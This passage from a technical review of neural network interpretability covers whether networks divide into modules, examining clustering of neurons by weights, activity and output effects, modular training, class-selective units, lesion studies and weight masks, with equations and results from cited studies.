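Redundancy could also explain the positive results. If several units are near-copies of each other, the algorithm will probably group them. They would then respond to the same image, and removing them all could do a lot of damage, but a set of copies is a much less interesting kind of module. Hod and colleagues argue against this explanation partly by noting that activation clusters, which should pick up copies more easily, aren't reliably more important or coherent than weight clusters. They also point to networks trained without dropout or weight decay, which should contain fewer copies. Importance stayed above chance in three of the four clusterings of those networks. The visualisation scores can't be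 checked in the same way, because the appendix lists the same numbers for them as for the lesions, presumably by mistake.

Redundancy could be part of the explanation, but is therefore unlikely to be all of it. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen a network for groups of neurons worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group does or how groups work together.

### Training networks to have clusters

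Ordinary training may produce only weak clusters, so Filan and colleagues tried two methods of strengthening them. One adds the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the loss, since low eigenvalues mean that the network is easy to divide. They tested this on a small network that classified 7×7-pixel digits. Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 without reducing accuracy. But shuffling the weights of the penalised networks lowered their n-cut further, to 8.14, so the penalty seems to have worked partly by changing the sizes of the weights rather than by grouping them. After pruning, the penalised networks were easier to divide than most of their shuffles, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%.

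The other method changes only the starting weights. The researchers randomly gave each hidden unit one of ten tags. They multiplied the weights between units with the same tag by 4.6 and those between units with different tags by 0.6, then trained as usual. After pruning, fully connected networks trained on MNIST had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary training, and lost essentially no accuracy. The method worked much less well for convolutional networks.

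A different approach, brain-inspired modular training, uses a connection cost like that of Clune and colleagues. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, argue that ordinary networks don't look modular partly because reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the loss. Their method penalizes long connections and occasionally swaps units to shorten them. On simple tasks, such as computing a formula, it produces networks whose parts are visible in a diagram. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to make decisions from rewards, and adds ways to extract the modules and describe their functions.

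### Separate clusters that don't specialise

Making a network clusterable would help interpretability most if the clusters also took on different jobs. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in convolutional networks and transformers. The paper first appeared in February 2025 as *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. The July revision, which has the new title, reports that the trained clusters don't specialise more than ordinary ones. That month, the first author also withdrew a 2024 forerunner, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*.

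They measure clusterability as the share of squared weights that stay inside clusters:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if weight $W_{ij}$ connects two units in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. If $C$ is 1, no weight crosses between clusters. With $k$ equal clusters, a random division gives about $1/k$.

Ordinary networks scored low. Spectral clustering divided a network trained on CIFAR-10 into two clusters with $C$ of about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5, and the results were similar for Pythia-70m, a small language model. Golechha and colleagues describe such clusters as "highly enmeshed". Filan and colleagues concluded that clusterability is common, but by a different standard. A network can be reliably more clusterable than its shuffles while most of its connections still cross between groups. The amount that crosses matters more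 for anyone who wants to study one cluster in isolation.

The researchers then trained networks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss and $\lambda$ sets how much clusterability counts. They simply assigned the units to four equal clusters in order, because starting from a cleverer division gave no lasting advantage. This worked well as a way of separating the weights. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) perfectly, with almost no weight crossing between clusters.

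The researchers tested whether each cluster was necessary by switching it off, and whether it was sufficient by switching off all the others. In the network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another was sufficient for recognising ships. But when the researchers divided an ordinary network into four arbitrary clusters as a control, these also specialised in different classes, so specialisation does not by itself show that modular training worked.

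The language models showed even less sign of specialisation. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma on chemistry questions sorted by topic. Hardly any cluster specialised in a topic, with or without the clusterability term, and the modular version did worse on the questions. In GPT-2, modular training reduced the overlap between clusters. When a single cluster could solve an example, usually only one or two of the four could, whereas in the ordinary model three or four often could. However, single clusters of the modular model failed on 80% of examples, so they were hardly self-contained.

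These results agree with Béna and Goodman's finding in toy networks that separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. The clusters could still specialise in ways that Golechha and colleagues didn't test. They chose the subtask categories in advance, and suggest that they may have tested at the wrong level of detail. The separation also applies within individual weight matrices, and other parts of a transformer can still mix information from different clusters before it reaches the next matrix.

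Modular training did have one benefit, which was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that made no difference to recognising it, until they had a minimal circuit. These circuits had 61% more parameters on average in ordinary networks than in modular ones. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different clusters, so removing those connections can't directly account for the difference. A smaller circuit is easier to study, even if it doesn't coincide with a cluster. But the researchers measured circuit size only in small image networks, because the pruning required too much computation for language models.

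## Grouping the same neurons by their inputs and by their effect on outputs

Hod and colleagues' clusters usually responded to related inputs but rarely served a particular class. Their networks may have had no groups of units that serve a class, or the units in such groups may have been spread across several clusters. The second is possible because Hod and colleagues built the clusters from weights and correlated activity, and units that respond alike can affect the output differently. One way to find out is to group the same units by their responses and again by their effects on the output, then compare the groupings. Lange and colleagues did this in several hundred small networks that classify handwritten digits.

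### Four measures of similarity

Each measure gives every pair of units in a hidden layer a similarity score, averaged over $K$ test images. Below, $h_i(x_k)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on image $x_k$.

Two of the measures are upstream. Covariance of activity compares how units respond across images:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k}\left(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\right)\right|$$

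where $\bar h_i$ is the unit's average activation. The score is high if two units rise and fall together. It is equally high if one reliably falls when the other rises, because the formula ignores the sign.

Input sensitivity compares what the units respond to within each image:

$$S^{\text{i-sens}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

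Here $\partial h_i/\partial x_p$ is how much unit $i$'s activation changes if pixel $p$ becomes slightly brighter, so the score is high if the same pixels affect both units. The two upstream measures can differ. A unit that detects the top of a 0 and a unit that detects the bottom may be active on the same images, which gives them a high covariance, but they depend on different pixels.

The other two measures are downstream. Output sensitivity has the same form, but uses the effect of each unit on the logits $y_m$:

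$$S^{\text{o-sens}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\sum_{m}\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

Two units score highly if turning up either one changes the logits in the same pattern, or in exactly opposite patterns.

The last measure uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss $L$:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

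This is how much one unit's effect on the loss changes when the other unit's activity changes. It comes from a proposal by Hod Lipson, who also worked on the connection-cost experiments. He argued that a function is localised in one part of a system to the extent that the part's contribution doesn't depend on anything outside it. (Most work on Hessians in machine learning differentiates with respect to the weights, but here the derivatives are with respect to activity.)

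A few very active units could dominate any of these scores, so Lange and colleagues also use a normalised version of each, $S_{ij}/\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, for a total of eight measures. The normalised covariance score is the absolute value of the correlation.

### Finding the groups with the highest Q

The similarities become the link strengths of a graph. Lange and colleagues remove each unit's similarity to itself and divide the remaining scores by their sum, which gives a matrix $\tilde A$ whose entries add up to one. They then score a division into groups with

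$$Q = \sum_{ij}\left(\tilde A_{ij} - r_i r_j\right)\delta_{g_i g_j}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j \tilde A_{ij}$$

Clune and colleagues applied the same score to wiring, but this version uses similarities instead of links. The chance term $r_i r_j$ therefore depends on each unit's total similarity to the others. Without this term, putting every unit in one group would always give the best score. A high Q means that the network divides into groups of units with similar functions, even if the groups have many connections between them.

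Checking every possible division of 64 units is infeasible, so the researchers search in two stages. They first find the leading eigenvector of the matrix whose entries are $\tilde A_{ij} - r_i r_j$. This eigenvector assigns a number to each unit, and the units are split into two groups by the sign of that number. The algorithm keeps the split if it raises Q, then tries to split each group in the same way.

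After that, it repeatedly picks a unit at random and calculates what Q would be if the unit moved to each other group or to a new one. It chooses among these moves at random, with better moves more likely. Occasionally accepting a worse move helps it escape divisions that no single move can improve. Starting from the eigenvectors and then making random moves gave higher scores than either stage alone.

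The search determines the number of groups itself, whereas in the clustering experiments with n-cuts someone has to choose it. The search rarely used more than six groups for a layer of 64 units. But Lange and colleagues warn that the chance term, which comes from the theory of randomly connected graphs, may not suit groups of similar units. They treat Q as only a proxy for modular design.

### Four units with two correct groupings

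The groupings can differ even in a network with four hidden units. Units 1 and 2 both copy an input $a$, and units 3 and 4 both copy an independent input $b$. Output 1 adds units 1 and 3, and output 2 adds units 2 and 4. The network therefore computes $a + b$ twice, with separate units each time.

Covariance links unit 1 to unit 2 and unit 3 to unit 4, because only units that copy the same input vary together. Output sensitivity links unit 1 to unit 3 and unit 2 to unit 4, because only those pairs affect the same output.

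The covariance graph has two equally strong links, each of which appears twice in the matrix, so $\tilde A$ has four entries of 1/4 and every $r_i$ is 1/4. The grouping {1,2} and {3,4} contains all of the similarity, and the chance term is $(1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 1/2$, so Q is 0.5. On the output-sensitivity graph, the same grouping contains none of the similarity, so Q is −0.5.

| Grouping | Q on the covariance graph | Q on the output-sensitivity graph | Effect of lesioning one group |
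|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0.5 | −0.5 | Without {1,2}, both outputs lose $a$ and keep $b$ |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | −0.5 | 0.5 | Without {1,3}, output 1 falls to zero and output 2 is unaffected |

Both groupings are correct. A researcher needs the group {1,2} to find where the network represents $a$, and the group {1,3} to disable output 1. If she had only the covariance clusters, she would find that lesioning each cluster harms both outputs equally, and she might wrongly conclude that no group of units serves a single output.

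Of the other two measures, input sensitivity gives the same groups as covariance. The Hessian gives the same groups as output sensitivity if the loss is squared error, but with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it would find no groups here. When there are only two classes, raising one logit has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering the other, and the measure ignores signs, so it links all four units equally.

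This example shows that the groupings can differ, but not that training would produce such a network. Weight decay, for instance, would favor a network where output 1 gets half of $a$ from unit 1 and half from unit 2, since this gives the same result with a smaller sum of squared weights. If both outputs did this for both inputs, all four units would have the same effect on the outputs and the downstream groups would disappear.

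### Agreement within each family and little across them

In the study's preprint, Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained nine at each of 30 settings, which varied the strength of weight decay, dropout or an L1 penalty (a penalty on the absolute values of the weights). They discarded 21 networks that got less than 80% of test images right, all at extreme settings, leaving 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks with random weights. The published version adds networks with 256 units per layer and networks with five hidden layers, and uses 100 untrained networks for each architecture.

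For every layer, they found the best grouping under each of the eight measures and compared all 28 pairs of groupings. They scored each comparison from 0 to 1, with a high score if one grouping largely predicts the other. Because they only compared groupings of the same layer in the same network, any disagreement comes from the measures and not from differences in training.

Groupings from two upstream measures usually agreed well, as did those from two downstream measures, but an upstream and a downstream grouping had little in common. Normalising the scores made little difference. Within both the upstream and downstream families, measures based on covariance or the Hessian differed moderately from those based on sensitivity. The same division between upstream and downstream groupings appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

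A reviewer pointed out that if many different groupings have nearly the same Q, two measures could have different best groupings even though both groupings score almost equally well on either measure. Lange and colleagues therefore took the best grouping for each measure, scored it on the other measure's graph, and averaged the two scores. In the four-unit example this average is −0.5, while each grouping scores 0.5 on its own graph. The results for the trained networks broadly confirmed the division, so near-ties don't fully explain it.

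The averages hide some variation. With weak regularisation, even the upstream measures agreed little with each other, and they agreed strongly only as regularisation increased. Upstream and downstream groupings agreed moderately under a strong L1 penalty, but only for the downstream measures without normalisation. The contrast between upstream and downstream measures is therefore clearest in well-regularised networks.

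### Why the groupings differ before training

Upstream and downstream groupings disagreed in the untrained networks too, and training slightly increased their agreement. So the networks didn't learn to separate the two kinds of function.

The likely reason is that the two families depend on different weights. Upstream measures depend on the weights between the image and the layer, and downstream measures depend mainly on the weights between the layer and the output. This is especially simple in the last hidden layer, where the effect of a unit on a logit is just the weight between them. Output sensitivity is then the same for every image:

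$$S^{\text{o-sens}}_{ij} = \left|\sum_m w_{mi}\,w_{mj}\right|$$

In an untrained network, the weights on either side of a layer are independent random numbers, so upstream and downstream groupings should agree only by chance. Any further agreement must come from training, which aligned the groupings only weakly in these networks.

The agreement between downstream measures is also partly built in. Small changes in a hidden layer have a linear effect on the logits of a ReLU network, except at the points where some unit switches on or off. With the usual classification loss, the second derivative is then

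$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j} = \sum_m p_m \frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_j} - \left(\sum_m p_m\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_i}\right)\left(\sum_m p_m\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial h_j}\right)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $m$. An untrained network gives all ten digits roughly the same probability. The first term is then about a tenth of output sensitivity, and the second only removes each unit's average effect on the logits. This would explain why Lange and colleagues found much of the agreement among downstream measures before training. It also means that two downstream measures are not independent evidence for the same groups. The upstream measures are a different case, since they came to agree with each other only through training.

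The disagreement therefore has less to do with what the networks learned than the headline result might suggest. But it still exists in the trained networks, so a researcher who tries to interpret them by clustering units with similar responses can't assume that the same clusters produce particular outputs. Methods that combine incoming and outgoing connections into one score, as some of Watanabe's did, may blend two different groupings.

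*Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect more alignment than this. It proposes the "canonical representation hypothesis", that training aligns the activations, the weights and the gradients of the loss with each other in any fully connected layer. If activations and gradients aligned fully, units that vary together would also tend to have related effects on the loss, so groups based on covariance should largely coincide with groups based on the Hessian. Agreement between the groupings increased slightly during training, as the hypothesis predicts, but they remained far from coinciding. Lange and colleagues didn't set out to test the hypothesis, and their networks may have been too small, trained too briefly or regularised in the wrong way for the alignment to develop.

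### Dropout and near-copies

Before running the experiments, the researchers wrote down four expectations: dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many units, weight decay would hardly affect Q, an L1 penalty would raise Q by removing connections, and all the measures would broadly agree. All four were wrong to some degree. Weight decay raised Q, the L1 penalty had a surprisingly weak effect, and dropout raised Q the most, especially for upstream measures.

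Q can rise because a layer divides into more groups or because the contrast between the groups increases. Dropout raised Q but barely changed the number of groups, so it must have increased the contrast. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes the units within each group behave like near-copies. This makes sense, because when dropout switches off a unit that has a copy, the next layer can still get the same information from the copy.

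A simple case shows how copying raises the score. Take four units in two pairs, with similarity $s$ within each pair and $c$ between units from different pairs. For this division,

$$Q = \frac{s}{s+2c} - \frac{1}{2}$$

If $c$ stays at 0.1 and $s$ rises from 0.4 to 0.9, Q rises from 0.17 to 0.32 because one unit in each pair has become a better substitute for the other. The groups are the same, and the pairs don't divide the work any more than before.

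Copying is therefore another reason, besides Clune and colleagues' control experiment, to be cautious about a high Q. Groups of copies could still help someone describe the network more briefly, by letting them study one unit per group and ignore the rest. Lange and colleagues suggest that copies may also explain Filan and colleagues' finding that dropout made weights easier to cluster.

The effect depends on the architecture. In the wider networks, dropout still raised Q, but its advantage over the other kinds of regularisation was much smaller. An L1 penalty showed some sign of increasing downstream modularity there, as the researchers had originally expected, but this result was fragile, because a slightly stronger penalty stopped the networks from learning. In the deeper networks, dropout's advantage on upstream measures was even larger than in the original networks. It raised upstream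 modularity most in the early layers and downstream modularity most in the late layers, which is further evidence that the upstream and downstream measures capture different things.

### Other small networks, and the limits of MNIST

*Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) had already compared units' responses with the effects of lesioning them, though less formally. It uses three small convolutional networks, trained on handwritten digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothes. The researchers recorded each unit's response to every test image, then used UMAP to draw a flat map that places units with similar responses close together. They coloured this map in several ways: by each unit's activity on an example image, by how selectively it responded to one class, and by how selectively its removal changed the accuracy on one class.

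The coloured patterns didn't match. In the clothes network, the units that were most selective for a class weren't necessarily the most active ones when the network saw that class. Lesioning some units improved accuracy on one class. The paper concludes that no single metric is enough to describe a unit's role.

This agrees with the later study but is much weaker evidence. The researchers compared the maps by eye, without measuring agreement or comparing them with random groups, and used only one network per dataset. They also lesioned units one at a time, so a unit could look unimportant if another unit duplicated it.

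Lange and colleagues' evidence is stronger, but it comes from fully connected networks trained on one easy dataset, MNIST, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether MNIST has a modular solution. The ten digits share many of the same strokes, so a good stroke detector will usually serve several classes, and we would expect grouping units by stroke to give different groups from grouping them by digit. The result might depend on the task. If a network had to name two side-by-side digits using separate outputs, the groupings by input and by output should be similar, because a unit that responds to the left digit would mostly affect the left output. The groupings should differ if the network only had to report the digits' sum, because units for both digits would affect the same outputs.

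The number of outputs may matter too. With ten classes, a unit's output sensitivity for any one image is only ten numbers. A language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens, so its units can differ in many more ways. This could make the disagreement larger or smaller. In the preprint, the researchers expected their main results to be robust. In the published version, they report that the disagreement persists in wider and deeper networks, but add that upstream and downstream similarity could plausibly align better in larger models and more structured tasks.

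### Activations and gradients in a language model

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a large language model, but some recent work tests parts of it. The largest study is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, for small groups of neurons that work together on many different prompts. For each prompt, they gave every neuron the score

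$$a_i = \left|\,h_i\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_i}\right|$$

where $\hat y$ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next. The score estimates how much the log probability of that token would change if the neuron were silent. They took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together on more prompts than expected by chance, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups, which they call communities.

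They then tested the communities on new prompts. A community explains a prompt if, in at least one layer, removing its neurons greatly changes the model's prediction, and keeping them while removing almost all the others changes it very little. Removing almost the whole layer must also change the prediction, since otherwise keeping the community would prove nothing. Communities of at most 128 neurons explained 10.3% of prompts. These explanations usually cover what some layers contribute, not the whole prediction.

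In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, Shilov and colleagues changed how they chose the neurons.

| How they chose the top neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.9% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation alone, in three versions | 2.5% to 2.7% |
| (Communities with shuffled members) | 2.9% |

Grouping neurons that are highly active together did no better than shuffling. Whether neurons respond strongly to the same text is apparently a poor guide to whether they jointly produce the prediction. We would expect this if Lange and colleagues' result carried over to a much larger model.

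However, the test only counts effects on the output, which favours any method that uses gradients. Activation-based communities might have done better on a test of whether their members respond to the same kind of text. The shuffled communities are also a harder comparison than random neurons. The researchers made them by exchanging members between communities that had already explained at least one prompt, so they contain many neurons known to matter. The experiment is good evidence that activity alone is a bad way to find groups that control the output, but weaker evidence about how different the groups are, because it doesn't measure how much the groupings overlap.

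Some communities seem to fit both descriptions. One consists of six neurons in six different layers that promote words starting with a vowel after the word "an", so they share both an input and an effect. Of the 20,339 prompts that the full discovered community explains, 99.7% end in "an". Other communities mainly share an effect. For example, two neurons in a late layer lower the probability of "fraction" and related words. Of the classified communities, 19.5% adjust the probability of particular tokens in this way, often across contexts with no obvious theme. A label based only on inputs would miss what these contexts have in common. But another language model classified the communities, and Shilov and colleagues caution that its labels may be inaccurate.

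### Requiring similarity on both sides

Researchers who want the neurons in a group to share both inputs and output effects can include both in the similarity measure. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each neuron in a version of the same Llama model with two lists for every prompt. One list gives each input token's contribution to the neuron's activation, and the other gives the neuron's contribution to each of the model's top five logits. They often found neurons with similar inputs and opposite effects on the output. If a cluster contains such neurons, switching it off can seem to change little because their effects cancel out.

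For each prompt, they calculate how similar two neurons are in their inputs ($s_{\text{in}}$) and in their effects ($s_{\text{out}}$), count negative similarities as zero, and combine the results with a harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2\,s_{\text{in}}\,s_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{in}} + s_{\text{out}}}$$

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If their effects on outputs are opposite, the score is zero. The researchers average the scores over prompts and then apply spectral clustering.

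They tested this on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs inside clusters had entirely opposite effects, compared with between 14% and 20% when they joined the two lists and used standard clustering methods. Their method is designed to avoid such pairs, so a low figure is expected, but the comparison shows how easily standard clustering mixes them. The clusters still weren't well separated. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64.

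The resulting groups have recognisable effects. Removing a cluster that the method labels "Dallas Texas" lowers the model's probability for "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raises its probability for "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing another cluster, which suppresses southern capitals, raises "Austin" to 98.4%. Grouping these neurons together because they respond to similar questions would hide this difference.

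The same distinction affects attempts to control a model. Arad and colleagues studied the components found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to split a model's activity into many components, with only a few active at once. Researchers can amplify one of these components to steer the model towards a topic. This worked much better with components that scored highly on their connection to the output than with those that scored highly on their connection to the input, even when the latter appeared relevant to the topic.

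The language model also shows redundancy, although its groups aren't simply sets of copies. In the six layers containing the "an" community, Shilov and colleagues switched off all the neurons outside the community, except four that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. They then removed the community's members in every possible combination and measured the change in the prediction with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Removing all six neurons gave an average divergence of 4.56, but removing any single one left it at 0.06 or 0.07, about the same as with all six present. One neuron alone could preserve much of the prediction, yet two others could largely replace it. In a community that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Lesioning neurons one at a time would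 therefore reveal an essential member of the copying community but miss the "an" community.

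## Isolating the part of a network that serves one class

Researchers who cluster a network find groups first and then work out what they do. Hod and colleagues found, using their class-range measure, that such groups rarely serve one class. Researchers can instead start with a class label, such as "car", and search for the units or weights that are necessary for classifying cars and little else. Because this search uses the labels, it can find parts that clustering misses, but it can also make a part look more separate than it is.

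### Class selectivity

The simplest candidate is a single unit that fires for one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how close a unit comes to this with a class selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it is active on only one. A unit that averages 6 on cars and 2 on everything else scores 0.5.

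A high score doesn't mean the unit serves a single class. Suppose there are ten classes, and a unit that detects wheels has an average activation of 1 on "car" and "bicycle" and 0 on the other eight. Its average outside its top class is 1/9, so it scores 0.8. With 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to 50 of them and not to the rest scores about 0.9. The index is also an upstream measure.

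Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's index with how much the loss on test images rose when they switched off that unit alone. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, selective units were barely more important than the rest (a correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they were less important (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, they were no more important than other units. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the index with mutual information, which also captures information a unit carries about several classes.

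Morcos and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that selective units help. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made networks more robust to lesions and their units less selective. Out of 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images were more robust to lesions than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying a network through such units could be misleading. The evidence for harm was only a correlation, since batch normalisation changes much else about a network.

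### Damage to particular classes

Overall loss is a poor test of whether a unit serves one class. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and a lesion destroys its ability to recognise one of them, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018).

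One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered it by 23 points on "youth hostel" and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, but none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. A version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet had a wheel unit, and the three classes whose accuracy fell most when it was removed all had wheels as an important part.

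With 365 classes, the largest drop in accuracy would be above zero by chance even for a unit with no special role. As a control, the researchers randomly rotated the layer's activity and removed directions that were mixtures of units. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing single units did. They also removed several units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number at random made almost no difference. Bau and colleagues later found the same pattern in their ski-resort lesions.

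Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class, but a smaller drop overall. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would suffer most from the loss of a unit, given the unit's selectivity for every class. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing, but it was still wrong in most cases. A unit's selectivity is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence of what it contributes.

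The two papers are therefore compatible. Selective units don't matter more than other units on average, but many of them matter a lot to a few classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a similar mixture, with some units important to most classes, some only to particular classes, and some to none.

### Networks trained to be less selective

Lesions can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place. They remove a unit from a network whose training took that unit's presence for granted, and they can miss a function that several units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tried to change the selectivity itself. They added a term to the loss:

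$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss and $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units, computed within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ makes selectivity costly, and a positive one rewards it. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective.

| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
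|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training ($\alpha = 0$) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Penalty on selectivity ($\alpha = -1$) | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Stronger penalty ($\alpha = -3$) | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |

On CIFAR-10, a smaller ResNet lost no accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about two percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network, to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet at $\alpha = 5$.

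The network might have spread its selectivity over combinations of units, which the penalty doesn't cover. To check, the researchers searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So most of the network can apparently work without class-selective combinations, but the layers near the output still have to bring class information together.

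*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes from these results that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring". That conclusion goes further than the evidence if the aim is to understand a particular network. Leavitt and Morcos showed that training can find good solutions with few selective units, but Zhou and colleagues showed that ordinary training finds solutions that rely on some selective units, so a researcher who wants to know why a given classifier recognises bedrooms still needs to know about its bed unit.

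It is puzzling that networks learn selective units if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity as ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

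The effect of lesions changed in a similar way during training. In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units in random order, both early in training and once the network was fully trained. Removing selective units from these layers did more damage early in training than later. In the last group of layers, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

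The researchers then applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the early and middle layers only. Starting the penalty before the first epoch made the trained network clearly less accurate, while starting it after one epoch or later barely reduced its accuracy. They propose that a network starts out nearly linear, so later layers can directly use crude class detectors in earlier ones, and that the selective units of a trained network are mostly left over from this phase. The activity of early and late layers was indeed much more similar at the start of training. But a strong extra term in the loss could also disrupt the first epoch for other reasons, and Ranadive and colleagues leave open how early selectivity helps.

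### A switch for every weight

All of these experiments treat a unit as the smallest part. Csordás and colleagues search among the weights instead, because classes that share a unit may still use different weights. They do this by training a weight mask, which takes five steps:

1. Train the network on its full task and freeze the weights, so that nothing can change them afterwards.
2. Choose a subtask, such as a subset of the training images.
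3. Give each weight $w_i$ a switch that is open with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Every probability starts at 0.9.
4. Adjust the numbers $l_i$ by gradient descent so that the network does well on the subtask with as few open switches as possible.
5. Keep each weight whose switch ends up more likely open than closed, and set the rest to zero.

The fourth step needs a trick, because a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. For each switch, the researchers draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and compute

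$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(l_i - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right)$$

The switch is on if $s_i$ is above 0.5, which happens with probability $\sigma(l_i)$. The network runs with the on/off value, but the gradient is calculated as if the network had used $s_i$, which changes smoothly. The mask is the on/off value rather than $s_i$ because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change the function that the network computes.

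To make open switches costly, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}} + \alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The strength $\alpha$ must be high enough that the mask removes weights the subtask doesn't need, since otherwise everything looks shared, but not so high that it removes weights the subtask does need. To set it, the researchers train a mask on the full task, raise $\alpha$ until accuracy begins to fall, then lower it slightly so that the masked network keeps, for example, 95% of its original performance.

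A mask trained this way shows which weights are enough for the subtask. To test whether they serve *only* that subtask, the researchers invert the mask, which removes those weights and restores the others. If the network then fails on the subtask but still does well on everything else, the weights were exclusive to the subtask. If it fails at both, the subtask shares weights with the network's other functions. Csordás and colleagues used inversion mainly on arithmetic.

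The masks are fairly stable. The researchers trained two masks for each of 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, spread over ten networks. The overlap between the two masks (intersection over union) averaged 93%.

### Recognising nine classes out of ten

Inverted masks are poorly suited to single classes, because a mask trained only on pictures of aeroplanes could succeed by making the network answer "aeroplane" to everything. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained each mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared it with a control mask trained on all ten. A weight that the control mask keeps but the nine-class mask drops may serve only the omitted class.

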